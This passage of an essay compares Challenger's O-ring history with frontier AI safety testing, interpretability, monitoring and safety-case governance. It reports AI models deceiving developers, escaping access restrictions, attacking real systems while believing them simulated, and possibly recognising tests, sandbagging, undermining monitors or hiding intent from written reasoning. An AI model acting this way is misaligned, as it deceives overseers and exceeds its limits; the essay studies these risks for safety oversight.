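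Developers can run the same model repeatedly in the situation where it misbehaved, an advantage over the booster engineers, who could not fire the failed joint again. The model doesn't always repeat the failure, though. OpenAI cautioned that its replays could turn out differently because of randomness and because its staff could not reconstruct each situation exactly.

### Thousands of tests instead of 24 flights

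The Shuttle's 24 safe flights ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent. A developer can test a model thousands of times. By the same calculation, 3,000 runs without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. (For large numbers, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of clean runs.)

But a widely used model also has far more chances to fail. Suppose it does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that 3,000 tests all miss this is

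(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

If people then give the model a million tasks a day, they should expect about 100 dangerous actions daily. The developer would need about three million tests without a dangerous action to rule out rates above one in a million with 95 percent confidence.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when agents can communicate. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack were not 1,200 independent trials. One model's actions can also affect a later test of another company's model. When the company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the contest described above, Opus found the post that OpenAI's model should not have made, and built on it.

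It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. More warm flights would not have shown how a joint would behave at 31 °F. OpenAI had designed its earlier evaluations for shorter tasks, so good results on them gave little assurance about a model that could work for days. The number of tests therefore matters less than whether they include the conditions in which the model would fail, and developers may not know what those conditions are.

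### A test the model can recognize

A cold O-ring stiffens whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may behave differently if it notices that a situation looks artificial. Suppose again that a model passes all 3,000 tests, and that it always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Then only the tests it doesn't recognize provide evidence about its behavior in real use.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests that still count | Highest failure rate compatible with the results (95% confidence) |
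|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If the model recognized 99 percent of 3,000 tests as tests, the remaining 30 would provide little more evidence than the Shuttle's 24 flights. The evidence could be even weaker than the table shows, because tests that offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave may be the easiest to recognize.

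A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that the real systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. A test may therefore exaggerate how badly a model would behave if it knew its actions were real, but the model may still do real harm if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize when they are being tested, and setting "specific blocking thresholds". Such a threshold is useful only if staff can measure this recognition, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

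In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety arguments for a harder case, a hypothetical future model. Its developers could not rule out that it was able to do badly on purpose in capability tests or undermine their monitoring, so a clean test record could not settle whether it was safe. By contrast, O-ring tests could mislead engineers only by failing to reproduce the right conditions.

### Looking inside the model

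Amodei proposed interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a remedy. He argued that developers who don't understand those workings cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior, and so struggle to rule it out. He wrote that behavior is an especially poor guide to deceit because testing a model for deceit is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would find a tendency to deceive or seek power that ordinary testing might miss.

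The O-ring history supports this argument. Flight data could not show what would happen 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, but Boisjoly's theory of how the seal worked gave him a reason to fear launching at that temperature. Amodei also observed that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of a danger, and therefore hard to win support for addressing it. Boisjoly had much the same difficulty when Marshall asked him to quantify the risk.

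Researchers have made some progress on the method. A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, but a technique called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons, known as features, that correspond to clearer concepts. Researchers can adjust a feature to test whether it affects what the model does. They can also trace circuits, which are chains of features that show some of the model's steps. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

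In an Anthropic experiment, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and Amodei reported that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a problem to find, and the tools were only part of their investigation. The result does not show that the tools would reveal an unexpected problem in a model that had passed its behavioral tests.

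The tools also cover only a small part of a model. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, it had identified at most about 3 percent of the concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of the millions of circuits that Amodei expected to exist.

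A partial understanding can be dangerous if people mistake it for a complete one, as managers did with Thiokol's erosion limit. A developer could make the same mistake if a scan found no sign of deception in the features researchers understood.

Developers can use a model's internal signals without fully explaining them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text produced at each step. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system added 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. The system could catch misconduct that a model does not write about, but classifiers usually work best on behavior like the examples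 used to build them, so they offer weaker protection against failures nobody has thought of.

Amodei was unsure that interpretability would mature in time. He bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei wrote that no unexpected behavior had yet become a major concern. That was no longer true after July 2026, so developers have had to manage serious failures without the scan he wanted.

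### Finding failures through use

The main argument for behavioral testing is that it already works. OpenAI built tests from the failures of its long-running model and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behavior in use. GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because internal tests revealed its problems before release, and OpenAI could decide to withhold it without first having to identify the mechanism of its deception.

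The boosters also showed useful warning signs long before anyone fully understood the joint. A program that waits for a complete explanation may ignore facts that already justify stopping.

However, learning from incidents depends on the early ones being mild enough to survive. Engineers had more than four years of warnings from the O-rings, but a model's first failure of a given kind may be dangerous. Limiting a model's use reduces the damage if staff can restrict what the model can access, but it protects less if the model can escape those restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did.

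Models can also become harder to observe as they change. Developers learn much from the reasoning that models write out, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat. If training punished such statements, a model might learn to omit them and cheat anyway. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see this reasoning. This helps preserve the evidence, but developers still need another way to catch a model that misbehaves without writing out its intention.

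### The authority to act

Better evidence helps only if people act on it, and NASA kept flying after the August 1985 briefing. Interpretability and testing could fail for the same reason at AI companies, whose managers face commercial pressure to train and release new models. OpenAI has said that halting its own training and evaluation hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

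The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) called the preparedness team the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart. The earlier two worked on controlling AI far more capable than people (superalignment) and on readiness for artificial general intelligence. In July, OpenAI had also moved safety work back into its research division, and its head of safety had left. Working closely with researchers may give safety staff more influence, but it may also make them less independent, which was the Commission's concern about safety staff at Marshall.

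Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had warned inside the company that possible new model designs might increase capabilities but make models harder to understand or control. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

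In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings may make other employees less willing to speak to outsiders, as the researchers feared. Their concern about model designs also shows why interpretability depends partly on who makes design decisions, since managers can choose a design that makes the model harder to inspect later.

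One proposed remedy is to give more people a veto. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the website LessWrong, recommends that four groups sign off on potentially risky deployments. It claims that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but not veto. Thiokol's individual engineers had no veto, but the company could have stopped the launch. Its managers withdrew the company's objection, so a veto is useful only if the person who holds it will use it under pressure.

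OpenAI's experience in June 2026 also shows the limits of this explanation. Nothing in the company's published account suggests that the staff who let the evaluation continue wanted to stop it but lacked permission. More authority would have helped only if they had also recognized the danger.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Some industries require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: safety objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

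Stating the temperature range that Thiokol's case for flying covered could have changed the argument on the night before Challenger's launch. If the case had covered only joints at 53 °F or above, the forecast would have put the launch outside that range, and anyone who wanted to proceed would have needed a new argument for colder joints.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before starting frontier reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

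On paper, this restores the burden of proof that Boisjoly thought had been reversed. A team would have to justify starting a run, so a gap in its evidence would count against going ahead. The guidelines also call for recording dissent. That might have helped in 1986, when Marshall's George Hardy did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

But Thiokol also normally had to show that its motors were ready, and the burden of proof shifted on the night before the launch although no one had changed a written rule. A safety case could fail in the same way if reviewers accept a weak argument for training and demand a strong one for delay.

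The choice of reviewers makes this a real risk. All the reviewers named in the proposal are senior managers, as were the four people who made Thiokol's final decision. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and he worried about relying on a list of identified risks. The analysis of the O-rings left out the possibility that putty would delay the motor's pressure, and a more careful review of the listed risks might not have found it.

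OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. OpenAI is right about the difficulty, but under a strict burden of proof, the training should not happen if nobody can make a convincing case. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI had started by assuming that its training must go ahead and that it would try to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should train a model this way only if it can guarantee that the model will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses.

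OpenAI has moved some way toward that standard. In 2025 Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of leaning toward release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment, whereas the September guidelines had covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it had also built a system that could stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

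OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to test some of its claims (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such subversion. Goodfire will analyze the models' internals.

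OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also say when redactions limit its conclusions. This is a better check than internal review alone, though Mowshowitz pointed out that it gives less access than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessors can challenge OpenAI's evidence, but the published terms don't give them a veto over training.

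Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed capability limits. Common standards could reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, but OpenAI did not say how to enforce them. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
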